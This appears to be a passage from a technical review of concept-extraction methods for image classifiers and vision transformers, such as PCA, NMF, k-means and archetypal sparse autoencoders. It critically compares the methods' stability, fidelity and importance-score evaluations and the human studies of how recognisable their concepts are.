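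When images were classified from activations that PCA or NMF had rebuilt using 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent. The original networks correctly classified about 76 per cent of ImageNet images and 84 per cent of CUB images. The loss is small given that, with 30 concepts, 30 numbers replaced 2,048 at each position.

The test is easier than it sounds for two reasons. Each class has its own concepts, so 30 per class means 30,000 vectors for all of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also considered only the top five classes as candidates, presumably the five that the original network rated highest, so choosing among them at random would match the original prediction a fifth of the time. They calculated the score error only for the true class, so it would not show whether a reconstruction had raised another class's score.

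K-means did badly because it replaces each activation pixel with the nearest of at most 50 centres. Reconstruction is a fair test of k-means as a way to summarise activations, but not of ACE as a whole, because ACE clusters image segments and does not reconstruct activations.

### Three networks and five measures

Fel and colleagues, who showed that k-means, PCA and NMF share one objective, also compared them on the penultimate layers of ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so the 16,000 are probably crops. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

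| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | lower |
| sparsity | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 | higher |
| instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 | lower |
| "FID" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | lower |
| "OOD" | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | lower |

If the relative error is the ratio given above, its square is the share of the squared activations that a method does not reconstruct. For ResNet-50, this share is 29 per cent with PCA, 32 with NMF and 44 with k-means. For MobileNetV2, it is more than half with all three methods. Accuracy fell only slightly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that much of what the concepts leave out has little effect on the predicted class. However, the two experiments used different rows and numbers of concepts.

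Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, but the values make sense only as the proportion of zeros:

sparsity = (zero entries in U) / (all entries in U)

Under their definition, PCA's score of 0.00 would mean that it uses no concepts. If the score is instead the share of coefficients that are zero, k-means's 0.95 implies 20 concepts, since k-means has one non-zero coefficient per row. With 20 concepts, NMF's 0.44 for ResNet-50 means that about 11 are active in a typical row, which is a lot for a viewer to take in. Sparse coefficients make an explanation shorter but not necessarily correct, since k-means achieves the highest possible sparsity by recording only one concept even when an image contains several.

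To measure stability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the concepts from different runs and compared each pair by cosine similarity. For two dictionaries with k concepts each, all scaled to length 1, the usual formula is

stability(V, V′) = max over all pairings π of (1/k) Σⱼ v(j) · v′(π(j))

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. Suppose one run gives the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing has similarities of 0.8 and 1, so the stability is their average, 0.9. The table presumably shows 1 minus this number, since lower is better.

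PCA's poor stability score has at least two possible causes that have little to do with the quality of its reconstructions. If two directions account for almost the same amount of variance, a new sample of images can rotate both within the plane they share, even though the plane itself is stable. PCA also leaves the sign of each direction undetermined. A flipped direction has a similarity of −1 to the original, or about 0 if the matching pairs it with an unrelated direction. If 8 of 20 directions flipped and nothing else changed, the instability would be about 0.4, close to PCA's actual score. The paper doesn't mention correcting for signs when it describes the matching, so sign flips could explain part of the result.

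A stable concept can still be an artefact. ACE pads its segments with grey in every run, so a cluster that reflects the padding could reappear each time.

"FID" here is a 1-Wasserstein distance, not the Fréchet inception distance that the name suggests, which is a common measure of generated images. It is the smallest average distance the original activations would have to move to become the rebuilt ones. It ignores which activation belongs to which image, so if a method rebuilt 0 as 4 and 4 as 0, the distance would be zero even though both reconstructions were wrong.

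The OOD (out-of-distribution) score measures how far each rebuilt activation lies from the nearest real ones. A method could do very well by rebuilding every activation as the same real one, so the score needs to be read together with the relative error.

### Is NMF the best balance?

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance and use it for the rest of their paper. On ResNet-50, though, NMF doesn't have the outright best score on any of the five measures. K-means equals or beats it on everything except relative error, and PCA has the best relative error and Wasserstein distance.

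The conclusion therefore depends on how much each measure counts. One way to make this explicit is to rescale each measure so that the best of the three methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then take the average:

| Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, NMF ties with k-means on ResNet-50 and leads on the other two networks. If stability counts double, k-means moves ahead on ResNet-50. If only sparsity and stability count, k-means scores best on all three networks. If only reconstruction counts, PCA does. The rescaling is also arbitrary. On MobileNetV2, it makes an OOD gap of 0.01 count as much as an instability gap of 0.39.

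NMF is a sensible default for someone who needs both a usable reconstruction and repeatable concepts, because its relative error is within 0.03 of PCA's on every network and its instability is less than half of PCA's. K-means is a reasonable choice, based on the same measurements, for someone who only wants a short, repeatable list of patterns.

### Why the last layer scores best

Fel and colleagues also ran the three methods on the output of each block of ResNet-50. Scores tended to be best at the last block, and they take this as support for the usual practice of searching a late layer.

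Late layers may instead be easier to summarise because images of the same class have increasingly similar activations. In the extreme case, every photograph of a dog would have the same activation vector. A single concept would then reconstruct the data perfectly and appear in every run, but it would not separate features such as ears and fur. CRAFT's recursion into earlier layers is meant to address this.

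Zhang and colleagues also prefer the last layer, but their reason is that concept weights there are the same for every image. This reason is about the importance scores, and it applies even if the concepts themselves are no better.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Importance scores need separate tests, because a concept may help rebuild the activations without affecting the prediction. Fel and colleagues adapt three tests from saliency methods. Each test changes an image's coefficients, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to compute the class score.

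- Concept deletion sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the concept that has the highest importance. The measure is the area under the curve of the class score. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so lower is better.
- Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and adds the concepts back. Higher is better. The paper's description has the least important concepts going in first, but its proof starts with the most important, which is the order that fits the aim of the test.
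- Concept μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and calculates the correlation between each group's total importance and the resulting drop in the score.

Fel and colleagues used these tests on eight ways of measuring importance and found that all three gave better results towards the end of ResNet-50. They then proved that some importance scores are optimal at the penultimate layer. The class score there is linear,

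y = Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w) + b

where uᵢ is the image's coefficient for concept i and w holds the class weights. Removing concept i changes the score by exactly uᵢ(vᵢ · w), whatever else is present. Removing the concepts in order of this contribution therefore gives the lowest possible curve, and adding them back in the same order gives the highest.

Four methods produce this ranking. Gradient × input multiplies the coefficient by the slope of the score. Integrated gradients averages the slope as the coefficient goes from zero to its actual value, but the slope is constant in a linear layer. Occlusion removes one concept and records the drop in the score. RISE averages the score over many random masks that keep the concept. All four also have a correlation of 1 in the μFidelity test.

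Suppose three concepts have slopes of 3, 5 and −2, and an image has coefficients of 2, 0.2 and 1. The contributions are 6, 1 and −2, and the class score is 5 if b is zero. The table shows the effect of deleting concepts in the order given by different importance scores.

| Importance score | Contributions, in order of removal | Class score at each stage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| contribution | 6, 1, −2 | 5, −1, −2, 0 | 0.5 |
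| Sobol index | 6, −2, 1 | 5, −1, 1, 0 | 1.25 |
| slope alone | 1, 6, −2 | 5, 4, −2, 0 | 1.75 |

The slope ignores how much of a concept the image contains. Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, ignore whether a concept's effect is positive or negative, so they rank a concept that counts against the class above a weak one that counts in its favour. VarGrad, which measures how much the slope varies under added noise, scores every concept zero because the slope never changes.

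The theorem helps in choosing an importance score, but it isn't evidence for the concepts. It applies to any dictionary at the penultimate layer, even one made of random vectors, because the vectors' effects on a linear score are always additive. Two NMF solutions that disagree about whether road counts for or against a class can both get perfect results. The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers.

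### How stable are concept vectors trained on labels?

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, argue that repeatable vectors aren't enough. They multiply two scores:

stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score of a concept vector when it has to tell its own concept from the others. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from N runs:

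consistency = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(v(i), v(j)), summed over all pairs of runs

The researchers tested vectors from TCAV, which uses labelled examples, not from clustering or decomposition. They used ICE only to gather example images for the object detectors. ICE produced 30 candidate concepts from photographs of people, and the researchers chose the three that showed heads, torsos and legs. They pasted patches showing these parts onto backgrounds of random noise. For the image classifiers, they used labelled pictures of stripes, zigzags and dots. They tested three detectors and three classifiers, with 15 runs for each setting and 80 training examples per concept.

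They compared three shapes of vector. A 1D vector averages over positions and has one number per channel, a 2D vector averages over channels and has one number per position, and a 3D vector keeps the value of every channel at every position. The table shows the last layer they tested in ResNet-50, with sizes for a 224 × 224 image.

| Vector | Numbers | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
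| 1D | 2,048 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 2D | 49 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3D | 100,352 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The 2D vectors are the most consistent but the least useful, so they would look like the best choice if consistency were the only measure. Their F1 score is lower than the 0.5 a classifier would get by always answering yes, if the test contained equal numbers of all three concepts. Fel and colleagues' instability measure has no counterpart to separability, so it couldn't detect this kind of failure.

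1D vectors had the best overall stability in all six networks, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend them as the default. The difference was especially large in shallow layers. In the first layer they tested in YOLOv5, an object detector, the 1D vectors scored 0.73, the 2D vectors 0.22 and the 3D vectors 0.20. This supports using one number per channel, as most discovery methods do, although the experiment didn't test those methods.

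Stability also rose with the number of examples, but in most cases 80 examples were only slightly better than 40 or 60. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60. ACE keeps at most 40 segments per cluster and uses them as TCAV examples, so it can reach only the lower end of this range.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild activations well from a few active concepts, but their dictionaries can change a lot between runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same SAEs four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. On the vision transformer DINOv2, TopK SAEs had a stability of about 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million activation vectors. Semi-NMF and a related method were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately at the same sparsity. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues,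 2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives 0.4 to 0.5 as typical for popular SAEs and compares this to losing almost half of the concepts when retraining.

That comparison is one way to interpret an average. A stability of 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts return exactly and the other half are new, or that every concept returns with a similarity of 0.5. The second case would be worse for a user because no concept would return exactly.

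Their remedy is to build every concept vector from real activations. An ordinary SAE can place its vectors anywhere. An archetypal SAE makes each one a weighted average of anchor points c:

v = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

With anchors (2, 0) and (0, 2), for example, the vector (1.5, 0.5) is possible but (−1, 1) isn't. Using every activation as an anchor would take too much memory, so the method runs k-means on the activations and uses the cluster centres as anchors. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each vector, so it can lie slightly outside the range of the anchors.

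*Archetypal SAE* reports that the constraint makes SAEs about as stable as the older methods, and that the relaxed version rebuilds activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The relaxed version's concept vectors also lined up better with the weights of a trained classifier than those of ordinary SAEs, and it was better at separating objects in collages of several synthetic images.

### Does the constraint cause the stability?

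*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability to the way training starts. The method calculates the k-means centres once and uses them in every run. Each concept vector starts as one of these centres, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training, although their encoders, which calculate the coefficients, start differently. If the dictionaries are still similar at the end, this may show only that training didn't move them far.

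To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung used the public example code for archetypal SAEs, which analyses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on a language model, Pythia-160m. The table gives the instability (1 minus the average similarity of matched concepts) and R² (the share of variance the reconstruction captures).

| Version | Instability, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Instability, Pythia | R², Pythia |
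|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the same k-means centres is more stable than the archetypal one, even though it has no constraint. Brzozowski and Chung also report results for an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, which exactly match the last row. They explain that the two are the same model written in different ways, so the match isn't separate confirmation.

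The archetypal runs on DINOv2 started with identical dictionaries and ended 0.243 apart, so training moved them apart, further than it moved the unconstrained runs. This is strong evidence that the constraint isn't necessary for the stability in this example. It doesn't show how the constraint would affect runs with different initial dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung tested this claim only on Pythia, a language model, and tracked the distance between two runs during training. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts move towards each other. For archetypal SAEs with random starts, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million pieces of text, while ordinary SAEs reached about 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence. A matching experiment on a vision network would be more relevant to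 the original claim.

Their other objection concerns cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. If all activations share a large offset, every concept vector points in roughly the same direction. For example, (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a similarity of 0.995, but subtracting an offset of (10, 10) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, the average similarity among the k-means centres for DINOv2 fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

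This objection is less certain because *Archetypal SAE* states that its activations were standardised, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library, but the large experiments in *Archetypal SAE* may have used different code. Brzozowski and Chung's main result doesn't depend on this, because they subtracted the mean in all the experiments in the table.

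They also acknowledge that they used only one class of images, one layer of one language model and the default settings, and that they trained for a limited time. They make no claim about the method's other advantages, so the results on classifier weights and collages stand for now. But the dispute affects how to interpret the 32,000 concepts that *Into the Rabbit Hull* found in DINOv2, since that study relied on the same kind of constraint to make its concepts repeatable.

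Starting every run from the same k-means centres is an effective way to get the same list of concepts each time, and it takes little computation. But researchers are misled if they treat the agreement between runs as evidence that the network contains those concepts. A stronger test would calculate new centres from a new sample of images for every run.

### The same problem for k-means and NMF

Part of this criticism applies to Fel and colleagues' earlier comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF. Shared starting points are probably the smaller issue there, because each run used different images. Still, NMF needs a starting point, unlike PCA, and a common choice is the singular vectors of the data, which may vary little between large samples of one class. If the experiment started NMF this way, that could explain part of NMF's stability.

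The offset matters more. Activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, so k-means centres and NMF vectors have no negative entries either, and the similarity between any two of them is at least zero. This similarity can be high by chance, about 0.75 for two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1. PCA's directions are at right angles, so an unrelated pair has a similarity of zero. The same instability score can therefore mean different things for different methods.

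If unrelated vectors have an average similarity of c, a method that found entirely new concepts in each run would have an instability of roughly 1 − c instead of 1. Dividing the instability scores by 1 − c crudely corrects for this. With c = 0.3, as for the DINOv2 centres, the ResNet-50 scores would rise from 0.08 to 0.11 for k-means and from 0.14 to 0.20 for NMF. PCA would stay at 0.38 and remain the least stable.

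The order would change only with a much larger offset. NMF would be as unstable as PCA if c were about 0.63, and k-means if c were about 0.79. Such values are possible, because the experiment used images from one class at a time, in a layer where images of the same class have similar activations. However, NMF vectors often contain many zeros, which would make them less alike.

Costa and colleagues describe a related measure, mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute similarity between any two vectors in one dictionary:

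μ(V) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, for i ≠ j

This picks out only the most similar pair, so the average over all pairs is a better estimate of c. Researchers already have the vectors needed to calculate this average and could report it next to every stability score.

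## What people can recognise and use

Experiments with people have tested whether the examples of a discovered concept look alike, whether different people give the concept the same name, and whether seeing it helps people predict what the network will do. A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, crops of blurred green background may look alike, but one viewer might call them "grass" and another "out of focus", and neither name helps to predict which class the network will output if the background doesn't affect its output.

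### Do the examples look alike?

The usual test of whether people can recognise a concept is to mix an image that doesn't belong into a set of examples and ask them to find it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* ran this test on ACE's clusters with 30 participants, who saw six images per question. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and 15 used concepts from a dataset labelled by hand. Participants answered 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

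Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish good methods from very good ones, or show that ACE's concepts are better than hand-labelled ones. ACE keeps only the segments nearest to each cluster's centre, so its examples may be nearly identical, while a hand-labelled category can include things that look quite different. Narrow concepts therefore score better on this test. The difficulty also depends on the intruder, since a patch of road is easy to spot among zebra stripes but one kind of fur may be hard to spot among another.

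Fel and colleagues used a harder version of the test to find out whether CRAFT's recursion, which splits a concept into sub-concepts using an earlier layer, makes concepts more coherent. Participants looked for the intruder among five crops, and it came from another concept of the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts found it in 70 per cent of questions for ordinary concepts and 75 per cent for sub-concepts. The 37 laypeople scored 61 and 67 per cent. Only the laypeople's improvement was significant (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for the experts).

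In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with examples of the parent concept or of the sub-concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence for recursion than it seems, because a sub-concept is a narrower group, and a crop from it will usually resemble its examples more closely than the parent's. Splitting the parent concept without moving to an earlier layer might have had the same effect.

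### Do people choose the same name?

In ACE's second experiment, the 30 participants compared four segments from one concept with four random segments from the same class, each shown with its original photograph. They picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6 per cent of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of answers.

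In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names imply different concepts in the network, and it is impossible to tell from the segments which is right if every person in them also has a visible face. The original photographs may also have prompted some people to name the object in the picture rather than the pattern in the segments.

Agreement on a name doesn't make a concept distinct. If viewers called every basketball concept "player", they would agree perfectly but learn very little. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that its galleries may encourage confirmation bias. They also see no calculation that could replace human studies, which are slow and expensive.

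### ICE's comparison of NMF, clustering and PCA

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the three basic methods. They recruited 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 17. Each group saw concepts from one method in one of three settings.

Participants answered 5 practice questions and 15 test questions, each about a different class. For each one, they saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the same concept among five candidates from that class, each represented by five example images. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The methods had found ten concepts per class, and the candidates were the five with the highest weights for the class score. Participants also described each candidate in one or two words and, at the end, rated the explanations.

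| Network and images | Method | Correct matches (%) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4 | 0.59 | 77.7 |
| | clustering | 66.3 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| | PCA | 37.8 | 0.52 | 78.3 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6 | 0.57 | 69.3 |
| | clustering | 44.8 | 0.53 | 75.1 |
| | PCA | 40.0 | 0.49 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | NMF | 81.1 | 0.70 | 79.5 |
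| | clustering | 78.6 | 0.70 | 75.0 |
| | PCA | 57.0 | 0.59 | 61.1 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but it beat clustering significantly only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people recognise clusters better than PCA's concepts. That holds for both ResNet-50 settings but not for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754).

NMF and clustering may not be equally good even where the results showed no significant difference. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the p-value was 0.159 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplied it by three, the number of comparisons. The uncorrected value would be about 0.05. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

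The clustering condition also differed from ACE. Zhang and colleagues ran k-means on feature maps (activation pixels from whole photographs) and assumed this would resemble clustering segments. Using the same activation pixels for all three methods gives a cleaner comparison of the algorithms, but it leaves out ACE's segments, grey padding and removal of outliers, any of which could change how recognisable the concepts are.

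The descriptions were compared by the similarity of their word vectors, and the methods differed significantly only for birds, where PCA did worst. Confidence and satisfaction also differed only for birds, where people were more confident with NMF than with PCA and more satisfied with clustering than with PCA. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were right 38 per cent of the time but reported 78 per cent confidence, the same confidence as people who saw NMF's. Asking people whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

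Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent. Someone who guessed all 15 answers would score below 20 per cent about 40 per cent of the time, so the rule probably removed more people from groups with unclear concepts. If anything, these exclusions raised PCA's scores.

Participants matched pictures with other pictures, which tests whether a concept's examples look alike and differ from those of the other candidates. The exercise is called "task prediction", on the assumption that people who can predict a model's output understand it better, but participants never predicted a class.

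### HU-MCD

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a newer version of MCD, the method that represents each concept as a subspace. MCD clusters activation pixels, which gives it blocky heat maps. HU-MCD clusters image regions instead. It uses the segmentation network SAM to divide each photograph as finely as possible into regions that each cover at least 1 per cent of the image.

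HU-MCD then processes each region without ACE's grey padding. It carries a mask through the network along with the image and discards values that depend only on the hidden area. At the region's edge, it fills in averages of the neighbouring visible values. The first layer processes the whole photograph instead, because this filling could erase the shape of a tightly outlined tyre. In ResNet-50, this lets in a band of surroundings about three pixels wide. If a region covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly so that a background region doesn't reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

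The remaining steps follow MCD, with the number of clusters set to the average number of regions per image.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes, using ResNet-50 for HU-MCD. Each of the 41 participants saw all three methods in random order and had to match a highlighted region with one of five concepts from the same class. They could select up to three concepts or none, so there is no single chance level.

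| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct matches (%) | 70.2 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| concepts marked as recognisable (%) | 67.1 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| recognisable and described differently from the others (%) | 61.0 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Each person answered five questions per method, or 205 answers per method in total. HU-MCD had 144 correct matches, ACE had 88 and MCD had 64. The differences between HU-MCD and the other two were significant.

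ACE's 43 per cent is far below the 99 per cent in its own intruder test. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that candidates from the same class can look alike. Galleries of calm and wavy ocean, for example, could each be coherent but hard to tell apart. An intruder test can't detect this redundancy if the intruder is obviously different.

People marked half of MCD's concepts as recognisable, more than ACE's, but matched fewer of them correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a class were very similar to one another. MCD had to find at least five concepts per class in the study, which may have made them more similar by splitting patterns that belonged together.

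HU-MCD's advantage probably comes largely from SAM. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM's training on human-annotated regions. People may recognise the regions because SAM outlines things as people do, regardless of what the classifier represents. One could test this by clustering SAM's regions with an untrained classifier and showing the results to people.

The deletion test gives some evidence about the classifier. For 500 images, the researchers masked concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell as they masked more of the image. They also started with fully masked images and revealed the most important concepts first. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD overall, though in places it only matched MCD. ACE's result for revealing concepts was close to random.

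ACE appeared to do better in its own version of the test, where the five most important concepts restored about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. But that test measured accuracy by the number of concepts, not the area they covered, and five concepts can cover most of a photograph. The methods in the newer comparison also rank concepts differently. ACE uses class-level TCAV scores, while HU-MCD calculates importance separately for each image, so better ranking, rather than better concepts, could explain part of HU-MCD's lead.

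### Activation-Based Concepts

Bianchi and colleagues tested ABC against CRAFT with a larger group of 217 people, mostly university students. They excluded one for scoring below chance. Participants answered 20 questions about each method's concepts. For each question, they saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. Choosing only the correct group earned one point, and choosing two groups earned half a point if one was correct.

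The average score was 94.9 per cent for ABC and 69.3 per cent for CRAFT (p ≤ 0.001). Machine-learning experts did no better than other people. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that CRAFT scored lower because it crops images without using the network's activity, which can leave confusing images among the crops, and because its default ten concepts often overlap, making two of the three groups plausible.

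ABC removes incoherent concepts and merges similar ones before anyone sees them, which makes its questions easier. This helps people who read the results, but the score covers only the concepts that remain. ABC could score even higher by discarding every difficult concept, including some that the network relies on. A fairer comparison would apply the same filtering and merging to CRAFT and report how much of the network's output each set of concepts explains.

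ABC and CRAFT differed by about 26 points in recognition, but only slightly in the deletion test. Using 5,000 images, Bianchi and colleagues blanked the pixels where a concept's map was in its top 5 per cent and recorded the fall in the class score. They removed concepts one after another, and then each one separately. The two methods' curves were similar, except that removing ABC's most important concept caused a larger initial drop. The researchers describe the methods' fidelity as comparable.

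### Do concepts help people predict the network?

The matching studies can't answer this question, but Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT and ACE on a benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues had first run with 1,150 online participants. People study images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, and try to work out the rules behind the predictions. They then have to predict the network's answer for new images. The score is

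utility = (average accuracy with explanations) / (average accuracy without explanations)

with accuracy averaged over three sessions. For example, people who had to predict whether a network would answer "husky" or "wolf" averaged 61.6 per cent without explanations and 94.5 per cent with CRAFT, a utility of 1.53.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
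| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| best of six saliency methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf task tests whether people can discover a biased network's shortcut. CRAFT helped a great deal, and part of the benefit came from showing where the concepts were, because accuracy fell to 85 per cent without the heat maps. The leaves task uses a palaeobotanical dataset to test whether people can learn a strategy that is hard for non-experts to see. On this task, accuracy with CRAFT was only about one percentage point higher than with the best saliency method.

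On the fox images, which represent a network's complicated mistakes, people did no better with any explanation than with none. Fel and colleagues conclude that this case needs more work. The concept methods also scored lower than all six saliency methods, and people who saw ACE's concepts averaged 47 per cent, slightly below chance. One possible reason is that both species share ears, snouts and fur, so recognising a concept does little to help people predict which fox the network will choose. Recognisable concepts may even have encouraged people to invent rules that the network didn't follow.

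These results support CRAFT as a whole but not NMF in particular, because CRAFT and ACE also differ in their image pieces and importance scores, and no condition used PCA.

### Why PCA's directions are hard to recognise

In the ICE experiments, PCA preserved the network's predictions best, but people recognised its concepts worst. Zhang and colleagues describe fidelity and interpretability as goals that can conflict. But fidelity depends only on the space that PCA's directions span, so rotating them within that space would preserve it while giving people different concepts to look at. ICA and varimax both use such rotations, but none of these user studies included them.

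Zhang and colleagues explain PCA's poor result with a sketch of two concepts, "mouth" and "eyes", each on its own axis. PCA moves the origin to the average activation, so one of its directions points towards negative values, which the researchers assume are meaningless in a network whose activations are never negative. K-means finds centres in sensible directions but may use two clusters for weak and strong versions of one concept. NMF finds both axes with only two vectors. This explanation is plausible, but the user study didn't test it.

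A contrast between two concepts, such as "mouth minus eyes", doesn't quite explain why a gallery of PCA examples would confuse people, because it could still produce a clear gallery of mouths. With three concepts, the gallery can be harder to interpret. Suppose eyes, mouth and fur are equally common and produce the activation pixels (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). PCA's first direction gives eyes a coefficient of 1.41 and both mouth and fur −0.71. The sign is arbitrary, so PCA may return the opposite direction, whose strongest examples are an even mixture of mouths and fur. A viewer who sees only these would struggle to see what they have in common. Adding the eyes from the other end would at least reveal the contrast.

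ICE chooses examples with high coefficients, so it shows only the positive end of each direction. It also chooses candidate directions by their weight for the class. Unlike NMF, PCA gives directions an arbitrary sign. Reversing a direction's sign reverses its weight, so the sign can determine whether the direction reaches the top five.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, instead showed the whole range of each direction by generating images for points from its lowest observed value to its highest. They first built a bank of artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. ICA recovered all three properties, PCA recovered frequency and phase, and NMF recovered none. They then looked in the first two layers of InceptionV1 for seven properties that earlier research on its neurons had led them to expect, such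 as green-purple contrast. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second, and ICA found all seven in both.

People can interpret PCA's directions when they see both ends. But early layers are a favourable case, because light and dark or green and purple are natural opposites, whereas "eyes" and "fur" are not. Dey and colleagues also did the judging themselves, and warn that they were more likely to notice properties they expected.

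Their display also put NMF at a disadvantage, whereas ICE's display favours it. They generated each image to match an activation vector's direction but not its length. Points along an NMF concept are multiples of a single vector, so they have the same direction and should give nearly the same image. PCA and ICA add the average activation to every point, so the direction changes along the axis. Dey and colleagues suggest that NMF's images vary little because of its non-negativity, but the choice of display seems enough to explain this.

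*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) compares PCA with k-means by colouring each pixel according to the PCA component whose coefficient has the largest absolute value. K-means separated a person's hair from flowers with three clusters, while PCA didn't, and the PCA picture hardly changed beyond six components. But taking absolute values gives opposite ends of a component the same colour, so "eyes" and "fur" could merge even when PCA separates them perfectly. Later components also have smaller coefficients by construction, so they rarely determine a pixel's colour. Dividing each component by its standard deviation and giving its two ends different colours would be a fairer test.

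ICE's highlighting could cause a similar problem, because it marks every position above the midpoint of each map's range. If PCA coefficients in an image range from −6 to 2, it marks every position above −2, even those where the concept is absent or reversed. With NMF, the lowest value is usually zero, so only positions with at least half the maximum are marked. The problem should be less common in the images that ICE used, because their average coefficients were high.

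The small number of classes is a less convincing explanation for PCA's result, because PCA came last in all three settings and, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trailed NMF by the equivalent of five or six of the 15 test questions. Still, each setting had only that many questions, and ICE's significance tests treat them as fixed, so the tests show that the results would hold for other people but not necessarily for other concepts.

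NMF led clustering by only about one question there, and a different set of classes could easily reverse that. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), however, used a computed interpretability index to compare individual neurons with directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder, and k-means scored highest. Its k-means groups vectors by angle, as in the work on visual concepts. But the index relies on measures of image similarity, and Klotz and colleagues found that a similarity score can be high even for an untrained dictionary.

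ICE took each test image from the 10 per cent that activated the target concept most, to make sure the concept was present. It did this for every method, so strong activations can't explain the gap either. Choosing images this way probably raised all the scores, so people would do worse on ordinary photographs, where concepts are fainter or mixed.

Researchers could distinguish between the remaining explanations by showing people the same PCA solution in three ways: with examples from one end of each direction, with examples from both ends, and after a varimax rotation. All three would have the same fidelity. If showing both ends closed most of the gap with NMF, the main problem would be the display. If only the rotation did, the problem would be the directions themselves.

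## Uses in inspection, model comparison and error analysis

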